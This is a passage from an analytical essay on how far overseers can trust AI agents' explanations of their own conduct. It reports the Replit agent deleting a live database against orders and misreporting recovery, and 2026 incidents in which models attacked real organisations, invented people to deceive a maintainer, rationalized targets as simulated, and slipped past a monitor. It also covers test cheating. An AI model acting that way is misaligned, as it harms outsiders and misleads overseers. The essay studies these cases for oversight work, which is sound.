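*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) comes closest to what an overseer needs. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a second role, the observer, which uses the same network as the assistant but answers questions about the assistant in the third person. They trained the observer to predict what the assistant would do and to recognize hidden instructions from the assistant's replies, rewarding it only for accuracy. One example shows why the separate role might help. The assistant claimed to have run code that it had not run and repeated the claim when the user asked, but the observer correctly reported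 that the claim was false.

They then tested the observer on five kinds of misconduct that it hadn't seen in training, including flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. Each method's score was the chance that it rated a random case of misconduct as more suspicious than a random innocent one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |
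| Giving the transcript to a more capable outside model | 0.828 |
| Training the assistant to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| Training the assistant to report on itself | 0.877 |
| Training a separate observer | 0.907 |

Asking the assistant directly performed worst among these methods. But after the observer's training, the assistant scored 0.892 on the same question, so some of the improvement spread to its ordinary answers. The test of cheating on coding tasks, the closest to the deleted tests, had only 40 cases. All the tests were yes-or-no questions about a single model that wrote no chain of thought, and the paper doesn't assess the accuracy of the observer's longer explanations. When the observer reasoned before answering, its score fell to 0.823, matching an outside model that also reasoned. The paper advises developers not to reward the assistant based on the observer's reports,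 because this could teach the assistant to evade the observer.

Another approach, in *Self-CTRL* (2026), uses reinforcement learning to make a model's descriptions of itself consistent with its behavior. A model that says it refuses requests involving discrimination should then refuse them. This consistency would help an overseer predict the agent's next task, but it wouldn't show that "obsolete" was the reason for the last deletion.

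### Whether the model knows more than an outsider

A self-report is worth asking for only if it gives the overseer information that an outside model couldn't work out from the same record. Researchers call this *privileged access*. Mayne and colleagues tested for it by replacing each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher, but by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The GPT-5 models had the largest advantage, with their own explanations scoring 35.9% and those from outside models scoring 31.7%. So outside models could supply about nine-tenths of the benefit, which is close to what Nisbett and Wilson would have expected.

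Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found that the models they tested had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They trained two small models to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter their own behaviour, and also trained each on the same kind of data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. In related tests, models trained on data about themselves did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. When the researchers trained models to write full explanations, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained specific, confident claims that were often false.

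| Study | What the model reported | Its own reports | Outside models' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | Why it gave an answer | 30–36% | 28–33% |
| Guo and colleagues | The effect of removing a hint | About 88% | 78.5%, from a fresh copy trained on the model's behaviour |
| *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* | Whether it had misbehaved | 0.907 | 0.684 and 0.647 after the same training; 0.828 from a more capable model without it |
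| Karvonen and colleagues | The effect of changing a prompt | No advantage | No disadvantage |

The large gap in the third study probably exaggerates the value of inside knowledge. The two outside models that received the observer's training did worse than a more capable model that hadn't, so the training may have suited them badly. The gap of 0.08 between the observer and the untrained outsider is still a real advantage, and it matters more to an overseer, who would choose the best monitor available. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports that leading models have privileged access to how they will behave, but that a model's skill at one such task doesn't readily carry over to others. Overall, the evidence suggests a modest advantage that depends on the model, the question and the training.

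A model that explains its own conduct better than any outsider can may still not be examining its own workings. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold. Such a rule would be reliable, and might be good enough for oversight, even if the system had no understanding of its own state.

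Earlier work at Anthropic inserted a concept into Claude's activations and found that the model sometimes detected the insertion. In a more worrying experiment, Singh and colleagues tried this on four open models and added a condition in which they left the activations alone and used the prompt's wording to push the model towards the concept. The models often reported tampering anyway. They seem to have detected something unusual but attributed it to the wrong cause.

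The hidden-behaviour reports had the same weakness. They were right about the French but wrong about what triggered it. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers knew which stockings they preferred but not why. An overseer could reasonably expect the coding agent to be better at saying what it did than why it did it, and a stated intent is a claim about why. This won't always hold, since the assistant that claimed to have run code was wrong about what it had done.

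### Answers that follow the question

A model's account of why it did something should stay the same when only the wording of the question changes. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) argues that models' explanations don't meet this standard. In the observer experiment, for example, one network gave different accounts of the same conduct depending on whether the question addressed it as "you" or asked about "the assistant". Anthropic's investigators also got different answers from Claude Mythos 5 to general questions than to pointed ones. An overseer who asks only once will miss such differences, which can themselves be informative.

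Models can also give contradictory answers to much the same question. In August 2025, after X briefly suspended the chatbot Grok's account, users asked Grok why, and it gave several conflicting reasons. At most one could have been the full explanation, but a user who saw only one would have had no sign of the others. When other people make a decision about a chatbot, their reason may not appear in its training or in the conversation.

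A model may also give the explanation the questioner seems to want, which after an accusation is often a confession. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six leading models guess people's ages from their writing, then gave them the correct answers and asked them to explain their reasoning. The most biased model was also much more self-critical than the others, using words such as "stereotype" or "stereotyping" in 68 of 114 explanations. The paper concludes that such explanations are better understood as "a genre of plausible text generation" than as a record of how the model reached its judgments.

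The researchers acknowledge that the word count is a crude measure, because a model could mention stereotypes without blaming itself. They also didn't test whether the model would have done better on another attempt after confessing. Still, the result should make an overseer wary of treating contrition as a sign of self-knowledge. If the coding agent replies, "You're right, I was hiding the failures," it may be agreeing because people usually respond that way when caught.

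### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building a program with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the program's live database, although Lemkin had told it to make no more changes. He asked whether he could recover the data by rolling the database back to an earlier version. According to his posts, which LatestLY reproduces, the agent's reply was that this was impossible and that it had destroyed every version. He then found that the rollback worked. Fortune (2025) also reports that he recovered the data.

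By then the press had reported the agent's account as fact. Analytics India Magazine reported that "there was no way to reverse the operation" and that the AI's own logs had confirmed this. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in its public record of AI incidents, lists "permanent data loss" in a text labeled "AI generated". But Replit's quick-start guide, as The Stack pointed out, described a rollback feature that covered database changes, so a reporter could have checked the claim without knowing anything about language models.

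The agent may have been wrong partly because the question was about Replit's platform and not about the agent itself. A language model is only one component of a product like this, and it doesn't automatically have information about what the others can do. CCStartup (2025) compares asking the model about those components to asking one department of a company about another it has never dealt with. The same article suggests that Lemkin's evident alarm prompted an answer in the same tone. Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, notes that Lemkin had been berating the agent and even had it write a grovelling apology to Replit's support staff. This could plausibly explain the agent's gloomy answer, but it remains a guess because nobody is known to have asked the agent the same question calmly in the same situation.

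The agent also wrote that it had deleted the data because it "panicked" when it saw an empty database, and SFist (2025) put the panic in its headline. This explanation is much harder to check than the claim about rollback. "I panicked" is what a person might write in an apology, so the agent could have produced it whatever had led to the deletion. To find out whether the empty database mattered, investigators would have had to rerun the agent many times from just before the deletion, with the database appearing empty in some runs and full in others.

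Such tests are becoming affordable. Karvonen and colleagues built an automated system that changes one detail of a prompt at a time and reruns the model to see which details affect its output. In one case, a Gemma model misstated the range of numbers a function could return in 26 of 30 runs. When the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 runs. A full investigation cost one or two dollars, although rerunning an agent with a live database and many tools would cost more. For the deleted tests, too, an overseer would probably learn more from reruns and a search of the code than from asking the agent again.

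## The 2026 security incidents, where a stated belief was accepted and then rejected

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to explain why several of its models had broken into the computer systems of real organisations. It first based its explanation on what the models had written about their situation. Six weeks later, it withdrew that explanation after questioning the models and rerunning them from many points in the original records.

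### What Anthropic said in July

The models were taking capture-the-flag tests, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Their prompts described the network as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left internet access open. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), Anthropic reported that it had searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered real systems, which belonged to three organisations.

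The most closely studied incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful code in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed the code. Early in the run, the model wrote in its chain of thought that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers around it gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

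Anthropic wrote that Claude believed the library was part of the simulation. The company thought beliefs like this were arguably reasonable given the prompts, and judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software around the model.) On this account, the people who set up the tests made the mistake, and the models did what the tests required.

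This is an intentionalist reading of the record. Anthropic wrote that whether an action is aligned or harmful depends on how the model understands its situation, so what kind of act the attack was depended on what the model believed. That is a defensible view of why intent matters, but the company also took the models' word for what they believed, whereas Hirsch treated an author's word only as evidence.

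Anthropic added that a human participant who had gone to the same lengths as Mythos 5 would probably have realized that this was no longer just a test. It considered the model's behaviour less than ideal whatever the model believed. Comparing the model to a human participant resembles the appeal to a postulated author, because it depends on what an imagined competent person would have known. Belief in a simulation also couldn't explain what Claude Opus 4.7 did, because in all four of its runs that model recognized that it had reached a real company's system but kept attacking.

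### The critics' reply

Outside critics objected that Anthropic's evidence for these beliefs was the models' own reasoning. Anthropic's own researchers had shown that a chain of thought can leave out what drives a model's behavior, so the critics were surprised that Anthropic described Claude's beliefs so confidently. They asked whether the company had examined the models' activations, or had inserted a line such as "this looks like the real world" into the reasoning to see whether the attack would stop.

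Some critics suspected that the models had adopted whichever belief was convenient. A model under pressure to finish its task and to write acceptable-looking reasoning can do both by concluding that nothing around it is real. The argument from the year 2026 seemed too weak for such a capable model to have reached by weighing the evidence. Even if these critics were right, the belief might have been sincere. A tool that read the network perfectly might confirm that Mythos 5 thought it was in a simulation, but the model would still be at fault for how it formed that belief.

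Other readers found Anthropic's account somewhat reassuring. A model that attacks only because it wrongly believes nobody can be hurt should be easier to control than one that knows people can be hurt and attacks anyway, since a clear signal that its surroundings are real should stop the first. Anthropic later tried such a signal.

### Why Anthropic changed its mind

On September 9, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its first analysis had been limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It now attributed the attacks to biased reasoning, where the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified what they were doing, and to recklessness, where they kept working on the task even when this could cause harm. It still found no sign that the models had goals beyond their tasks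 or had tried to evade oversight.

Anthropic still wanted to know what Mythos 5 had believed, but it now treated "this is a simulation" as a claim to test against rival explanations. This is close to Hirsch's method for interpreting a poem.

Investigators first showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the model had received during the run, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies classified 79% of these outputs as evidence of a real system. In its reasoning during the run, the model had clearly classified only three of them, or about 1%, that way. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

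The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the copies had to answer the question and the original model did not. But even without the cases it ignored, the model interpreted fewer than 2% of the outputs as real. A better defence is that its prompt had told it everything was simulated, and test networks often include realistic details. That was a good reason to start out sceptical, but the model should have become less sceptical as evidence built up. Suppose the prompt justified odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each piece of evidence was only twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent pieces would multiply the odds of the real internet by 2⁷, or 128, making it the more likely explanation. Many of the results Mythos 5 saw were surely not independent, but it took more than 1,800 actions and had plenty of opportunity to reconsider.

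Instead, the model became more certain that it was in a simulation. Investigators stopped the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to publishing the code, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. Within 200 actions the figure had fallen to about 15%, and it was near zero when the model published the code. It later jumped to about 40%, just after the software replaced older parts of the record with a summary, as it does when a record grows too long. The answers therefore depended partly on how much of its own earlier reasoning the model could see.

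The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. The share admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when investigators described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't see. Anthropic thinks this suggests that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people. That is a reason to doubt the model's sincerity, but not a strong one, because the model may have taken the promise of privacy as a hint that it had something to confess, and models often give the answer that a question seems to invite. Anthropic itself says the effect is not large.

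When Mythos 5 did admit some chance of harm, investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it took back the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it dismissed that figure as a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%, though it had learned nothing new about the target. Anthropic concludes that at least one of two contradictory answers cannot be an honest report of the model's beliefs. If the belief instead changed with each question, it was too unstable to explain an attack that lasted for hours.

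### Changing the evidence and watching the conduct

Resampling can test a stated belief without relying on the model's own account. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought its surroundings were simulated, then evidence that they were real should have made it attack less often. Investigators reran it from two points, while it was still exploring and just before it committed to publishing the code. In some reruns they added signs of a real system, such as genuine security certificates.

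At the later point, the model's reasoning accepted that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns with these signs, up from about 11% without them. The signs didn't significantly change its conduct. It still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of reruns from the later point and 74–89% from the earlier one. In one rerun it wrote that it was "proceeding regardless". The investigators then tried plainer messages.

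| What investigators added | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Signs that the systems were real | Went ahead about as often as before |
| A line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet | Never published the code by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so |
| A reminder, just before its next step, to touch only systems named in the task | Stopped in 90% of reruns |
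| The same reminder, three steps earlier | Stopped in 40% of reruns |

The best evidence in the model's favour came from the unambiguous notice, which should have made no difference if Mythos 5 had been wholly indifferent to whether it was attacking real systems. The results fit a model that stops when it is certain the target is real but continues when it thinks the target might be real. That would be recklessness in the sense the US Supreme Court used in *Counterman*, and a sincere belief that the target was probably simulated would be a poor defence.

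The reminder's fading effect suggests that the stated belief may have had little influence either way. Anthropic describes a "momentum effect", in which a few steps of the model's own activity could override an instruction it had obeyed when the instruction was fresh. The signs of a real system may also have failed because the record already contained a plan, which the model continued. This weakens the method too, because each rerun starts with everything the model had done up to that point, and some of the harmful conduct may come from that record.

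An overseer could test the coding agent in a similar way by adding a note, just before the deletion, showing that the program still uses the functions the three tests check. If the agent acknowledges the note but still deletes the tests as often as before, its belief that they were obsolete was probably not the reason.

### What the activations added

Anthropic also looked for signs inside the network that Mythos 5 doubted its own statements. One tool measures how closely the activations resemble those that usually precede a particular word. In sentences where the model called the environment simulated, words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences, even though the sentences expressed no doubt. Another tool turns activations into a paragraph of ordinary language. In its reasoning, the model called the environment simulated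 at 234 actions, and for 44 of them (19%) the tool's description indicated that the environment was real.

The same tool's descriptions suggested rationalization in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which the model had said that its actions were harmless. One described the model as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation, so the tool may only have been summarizing the text. The tool can also produce false descriptions, and its output is more text that somebody has to interpret.

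Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive by themselves. They are consistent with the answers to follow-up questions, but the investigators found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading, so it may have been mistaken about its situation rather than lying.

### Models whose stated beliefs did guide them

The internal research model from the July report provides evidence on the other side. It had attacked a company's systems, recognized that the company was real, and stopped. When investigators reran it from that point, it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of reruns, so it may have stopped by luck the first time. They then inserted statements into its reasoning, as the critics had suggested. It backed off every time after a statement that the situation was real, in 14% of reruns after a neutral statement, and never after a statement that the internet was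 simulated.

So what this model wrote in its reasoning about its surroundings had a large effect on what it did, and an overseer would have been wrong to dismiss it. But the experiment doesn't show that the model would write "this is real" whenever the evidence called for it, and the model was also biased against that conclusion. While it was considering the question, it interpreted 31% of its observations as signs of a real system, whereas a separate copy that saw them one by one interpreted 66% that way.

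Claude Opus 4.7 gave a different excuse. When asked, it said in 89% of answers that its target was a real company, but in 75% it also said that it had permission to be there. Its behavior matched that account. The model engaged with the company's system in about two-thirds of reruns, with or without a business registration record that made the company look more real. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model read the system without changing anything. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero. But the belief that guided the model was baseless, and when investigators asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that it had none.

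These cases help to explain why Anthropic still trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers more than its other methods. It says researchers have the most experience interpreting them, whereas the results of resampling and interpretability tools depend heavily on technical details. That experience did not prevent the mistake in July, but most of the September findings came from comparing what the models said under different conditions. Other models graded most of these outputs, and Anthropic has more confidence in such comparisons than in any single percentage.

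### The monitor that accepted the excuse

Anthropic then checked whether its automated monitors would have caught the attacks. One monitor, which reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The chain of thought included the claim that the environment was simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. When investigators gave it only the messages, commands and results, without the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

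Without the reasoning, the monitor read the record much as Wimsatt and Beardsley read a poem. This clearly worked better for Mythos 5. But the same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model eventually wrote in its reasoning that it had done harm. Its messages, commands and results raised no alarm. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigating any alarm, would therefore have caught both attacks, but it would also have produced more false alarms. A different monitor, which checks actions before they happen, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because the research model's attack closely resembled an ordinary exercise.

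### The same model in a British test

All these experiments come from Anthropic, the company that made the models. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to its records and staff for an independent investigation lasting at least eight weeks. METR appears not to have published its findings by early December 2026. METR researchers published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) in October, but it relied only on the company's own risk report and did not examine the incidents.

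The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated a separate incident from its own tests in July. This time the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. According to its *Incident Report*, models took unauthorized action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, the model tried to get harmful code into a real software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code. A human reviewer refused it, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

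The reviewer could reject the code without knowing what the agent believed. AISI didn't claim to know either, writing in August that its analysis presented "a mixed picture" of the extent to which the agent thought it was in a fictional scenario. Anthropic's statement, less than a week earlier, had been less cautious. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage of reasoning in which the model thought that GitHub, the website hosting the project, was probably "genuinely real". The model still treated the developers it found there, whom it needed to deceive, as part of the test.

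The Record reports that a smaller model that summarizes Mythos 5's reasoning appeared at one point to refuse to continue because the plans involved deceiving people. AISI took this as evidence that the reasoning was deceptive. The evidence seems weak because the refusal suggests that the plans were objectionable, but not that Mythos 5 disbelieved its own account of them.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) describes the use of fake identities as "a severe form of dishonesty". This judgment doesn't depend much on the model's belief that it was in a simulation. The fake identities could help only if the maintainer thought they were real, so the plan shows an intention to deceive even if the model thought the maintainer was part of the exercise.

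### Attacking what it says it would harm

AISI published its own study on the same day, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers reran the model from the point just before it submitted the harmful code. They edited the software's summary of the run so far, removing words such as "persona" that wrongly suggested the maintainer was fictional. They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the internet was real and that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. In some reruns, the model continued its task while a simulator stood in for the outside world. In others, the researchers asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

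When the researchers added about four statements, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the test. With all 16 statements added, it still continued the attack in every rerun. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 reruns. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so not all of the reruns they counted reached a harmful act.

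Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question, because when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in only three, all Anthropic's. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that the researchers were testing its alignment.

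These answers were correct, so Mythos 5 could recognize a real person. But a model that considers harm when asked about it directly may not do so while working on its task. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs in which it attacked mentioned real-world harm anywhere in the reasoning. The answer may therefore be a new judgment prompted by the question, rather than a report of something that guided the attack. If a model says "yes, that would hurt someone", an overseer learns that it can recognize the harm, but not that it will act accordingly.

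The models' reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often bad. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared in the answers. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 49%, it described the maintainer's invitation to give feedback or contribute as suspicious. In 17%, it argued that no legitimate test would require an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer couldn't be one. This argument is circular because it assumes the test required the attack.

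Every invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion, and less capable Claude models made fewer of these errors, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers conclude that Mythos 5 was probably using motivated reasoning. They read the models' answers and judged for themselves which arguments were invalid, but the arguments they give as examples are hard to defend. They suspect that training rewarded reasoning that allowed a task to continue, but they lacked the information about training to test this.

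Anthropic looked for a cause but found no definite one. It found that models often train in simulated environments, which may teach them to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. If so, a model could have this bias without pretending to believe anything. Mythos 5's training also left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure. Anthropic regrets this and thinks it probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

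### Counting the conduct despite the excuse

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model writes in its reasoning that it is in a simulation. Models sometimes write this when it is false, as both incidents showed. OpenAI has found signs of the same belief in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use. If evaluators excused an attack whenever the model called its target simulated, a model that habitually made that claim would pass every test.

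This advice resembles anti-intentionalism in that the stated belief is no excuse. But the evaluators want to know what the model is likely to do next, and Wimsatt and Beardsley would have considered that question biography rather than criticism.

One objection is that in most tests the belief is true. A person who shoots at targets in a video game has not shown a willingness to shoot people. AISI ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise in 60% of its runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. But in 89% of Astra's runs, its reasoning correctly stated that the responses it received were fabricated. The researchers accept that this makes Astra's result harder to interpret. They reply that the attacks still broke the rules the model had been given for the exercise, which is concerning even if no real person could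 have been hurt.

Good behaviour in a test is open to a similar doubt. Newer Claude models attacked much less often than Mythos 5 in these scenarios. Claude Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver harmful code in 0.3% of runs, and Opus 5.5 in none. Anthropic had already seen newer models improve in its own tests and thinks better training is responsible. But the newer models also suspected far more often that their alignment was being tested, whereas Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to situations the models took to be real.

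## What weight a stated intent should carry in different oversight decisions

Järviniemi and colleagues were advising test scorers, who can count an attack regardless of what the model wrote about it. The overseer of a working agent has more to decide. After the agent deletes the three tests, someone has to choose whether to restore them, find out why the agent deleted them, perhaps change its training, tell anyone affected, and determine who is responsible for the damage. Only some of these decisions depend on what the agent intended.

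### Five decisions

| Decision | What it depends on | Does it need the agent's intent? | What the word "obsolete" is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or reverse an action | The harm it could do and the cost of stopping it | No | A pointer to files worth checking |
| Report an incident | What happened and whom it affected | No | Something to quote as the agent's own account |
| Diagnose the cause | Which explanation best predicts the agent's conduct | Yes | A hypothesis to test |
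| Retrain the model | The diagnosis, and what the new training would reward | Yes, through the diagnosis | Nothing, as a ground for reward |
| Assign responsibility | Who could have prevented the harm and how much care they took | Usually not | Little |

In July 2026, UK AISI learned that its test agents were making attacks when it noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Such transfers are a reason to halt a test whatever the agent believes. Waiting for an explanation takes time, and the explanation can make the decision worse. For example, Anthropic's monitor passed most of Mythos 5's attack because the model had called its target simulated.

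Incident reports can't be delayed until someone explains the model's motive, either. AISI told the public in August what the agents had done to real people and organisations. Its study of why Mythos 5 had done it was published on October 23, twelve weeks after the security team noticed the transfers.

AISI also keeps motive out of its statistics. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that reaches a goal by a shortcut, and applies the label without necessarily implying an intent to deceive. Every model in its analysis of cybersecurity tests tried to cheat some of the time. AISI would have had much less to report if it had needed to establish intent first, because the models often didn't mention the cheating in their chains of thought, and when asked about it, they said it was wrong less than half the time. They often described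 it as allowed, and AISI accepts that some of them may have misunderstood the rules.

That possibility doesn't change the count of cheating cases, but it matters a great deal to anyone trying to prevent cheating. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that sees the harm and goes ahead.

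One of their simulated cases resembles the deleted tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was working on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who was closing his company and had paid himself $35,000 from its funds. Marcus asked it to tidy a list of assets and said that the line recording the payment was outdated. GPT-5.5 removed the line and described it as "outdated" in its report. Because Marcus had supplied that word, its use is weak evidence of what the model had concluded for itself.

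GPT-5.5 never wrote that it was helping to hide a fraud, but it had already read a lawyer's instruction to send investors nothing until she approved the figures, and it later refused to rewrite the board's minutes to show approval of the payment. In another run of the same scenario, it recognized that the figure Marcus wanted to send would mislead investors and refused to send it. Lynch and colleagues judge what a model understood from comparisons like this, the alternatives it had, and a cautious reading of its reasoning. The other run shows that GPT-5.5 could recognize the problem, but doesn't show that it recognized the problem when it deleted the line.

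Any mistake in the diagnosis carries over into retraining. If the coding agent made its deletions to get a clean result, training it on examples of careful checking might only teach it to describe its deletions more carefully.

### What an excuse is worth

For the diagnosis, an overseer can treat the agent's answer like any other evidence and ask how much it should change the odds. Suppose that 10% of deletions like this one are deliberate cheating, meaning that the agent removed the tests to get a clean result and knew they might reveal a fault. Suppose also that 99% of innocent agents give a benign explanation when asked, and 1% wrongly admit to cheating. Among guilty agents, 80% give a benign explanation and 20% admit it. All these numbers are invented. In 1,000 deletions, they work out as follows:

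| The agent's answer | Deliberate cheating (100 cases) | Innocent (900 cases) | Chance that it was deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A benign explanation | 80 | 891 | 80 / 971 = 8% |
| An admission | 20 | 9 | 20 / 29 = 69% |

The benign explanation lowers the chance of cheating from 10% to about 8%. An admission raises it to about 69%. The difference comes from how often guilty and innocent agents give each answer:

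odds after the answer = odds before × (rate among the guilty / rate among the innocent)

The odds that the agent is guilty start at 1 to 9. A benign explanation multiplies them by 0.80 / 0.99, or about 0.8, which hardly changes them, because a guilty agent is nearly as likely to give one as an innocent agent. An admission multiplies them by 0.20 / 0.01, or 20.

The result would be very different if 95% of guilty agents admitted cheating. Only 5 of the 100 would then give a benign explanation, against the same 891 innocent ones. The chance of cheating would rise to about 91% after an admission and fall to about 0.6% after a benign explanation, so "obsolete" would be very good evidence of innocence. How strongly an agent's explanation counts as evidence therefore depends mostly on how the same kind of agent behaves when it has something to hide.

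Whether 8% is low enough depends on the decision. Suppose that withdrawing an innocent agent wastes 10 days of work and keeping a cheat in service wastes 40. With a chance *p* of cheating, withdrawing the agent is better when

40*p* > 10(1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above 20%. The overseer would keep the agent at 10% and also at 8%, so the benign explanation has changed nothing. It could change the decision only if the threshold happened to lie between those two figures. An admission would push the chance well past 20%.

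A test of the agent's conduct can be far more informative than its explanation. Suppose the overseer reruns the agent with equally outdated tests that happen to pass, and it leaves them alone. If guilty agents leave such tests alone 90% of the time and innocent ones 10%, then 72 guilty and about 89 innocent agents would do so among those that gave a benign explanation. The chance of cheating would rise from 8% to about 45%. This assumes that the explanation and the rerun are independent once we know whether the agent is guilty, which may not be quite true.

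Nobody has measured these rates for deleted tests. Mayne and colleagues counted misleading explanations from models with no obvious reason to misreport, so their counts don't supply the missing figures. AISI's results suggest that models that cheat don't reliably admit it. Training can also make denial almost certain, in which case a benign answer is almost no evidence of benign intent. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) showed this in *Did you lie?* by building models with hidden habits. One learned to treat every user as female. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it reasoned that the user was a woman and chose feminine word forms. But it denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly, after reasoning that it did know and should deny it.

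Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors that an overseer might use instead of relying on the agent's word, and concluded that no current detector can support confident claims about what a model believes. They ran the detectors on 13 models of this kind and scored each by averaging the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. Three detectors, which used the network's activations or the probabilities it gave to certain words, had median scores between 0.50 and 0.65. The fourth read the chain of thought and reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

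### Admissions and the law of evidence

American courts also treat damaging admissions and excuses differently. Witnesses usually can't repeat what somebody said outside court as proof that it is true, but courts make an exception for statements against the speaker's interest. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994) explains why. Police had stopped Reginald Harris and found 19 kilograms of cocaine in his car. Harris admitted carrying the drugs and said they belonged to Fredel Williamson. Harris later refused to testify, so the trial judge let a federal agent tell the jury what he had said.

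Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that even people who aren't especially honest tend not to incriminate themselves unless they believe what they are saying. But they readily excuse themselves, truthfully or not, and including an excuse in a confession doesn't make the excuse more credible. She added that one of the best ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth that looks damaging to the speaker. Harris had done something like this. His early account included a Cuban supplier's note and a delivery to a dumpster, details he later said he had made up. The Court held that judges must examine such a confession statement by statement, and it sent the case back because nobody had done so.

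An overseer can divide an agent's answer in the same way. Suppose the agent says, "I deleted the tests because they were failing, but I had already checked that the new code was correct." The first half counts against the agent and deserves some weight, but the second half excuses the deletion and needs separate support, such as a record of the check. An admission also has to concern the point in dispute. If the dispute is about motive, "I wanted a clean result" is a relevant admission, while "Yes, I deleted three tests" only repeats what the command log already shows.

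A weakness of the comparison, however, is that O'Connor's reasoning depends on people knowing they have something to lose. Harris faced years in prison, but a model may have no comparable stake, or its training may have rewarded apologies, so an admission could be its easiest reply. The twentyfold effect in the invented example comes from assuming that innocent agents almost never confess, and an overseer can't justify that assumption by pointing to the law.

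In criminal cases, the *Federal Rules of Evidence* require a damaging statement to be supported by corroborating circumstances that clearly indicate it is trustworthy. Since December 2024, they have required judges to consider all the circumstances in which the person made the statement, along with any evidence that supports or undermines it. North Dakota Courts adopted a similar change in March 2026. The corroboration requirement suits models better than the rest of the rule because it doesn't rely on the speaker's fear of punishment.

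### Models that confess to things they haven't done

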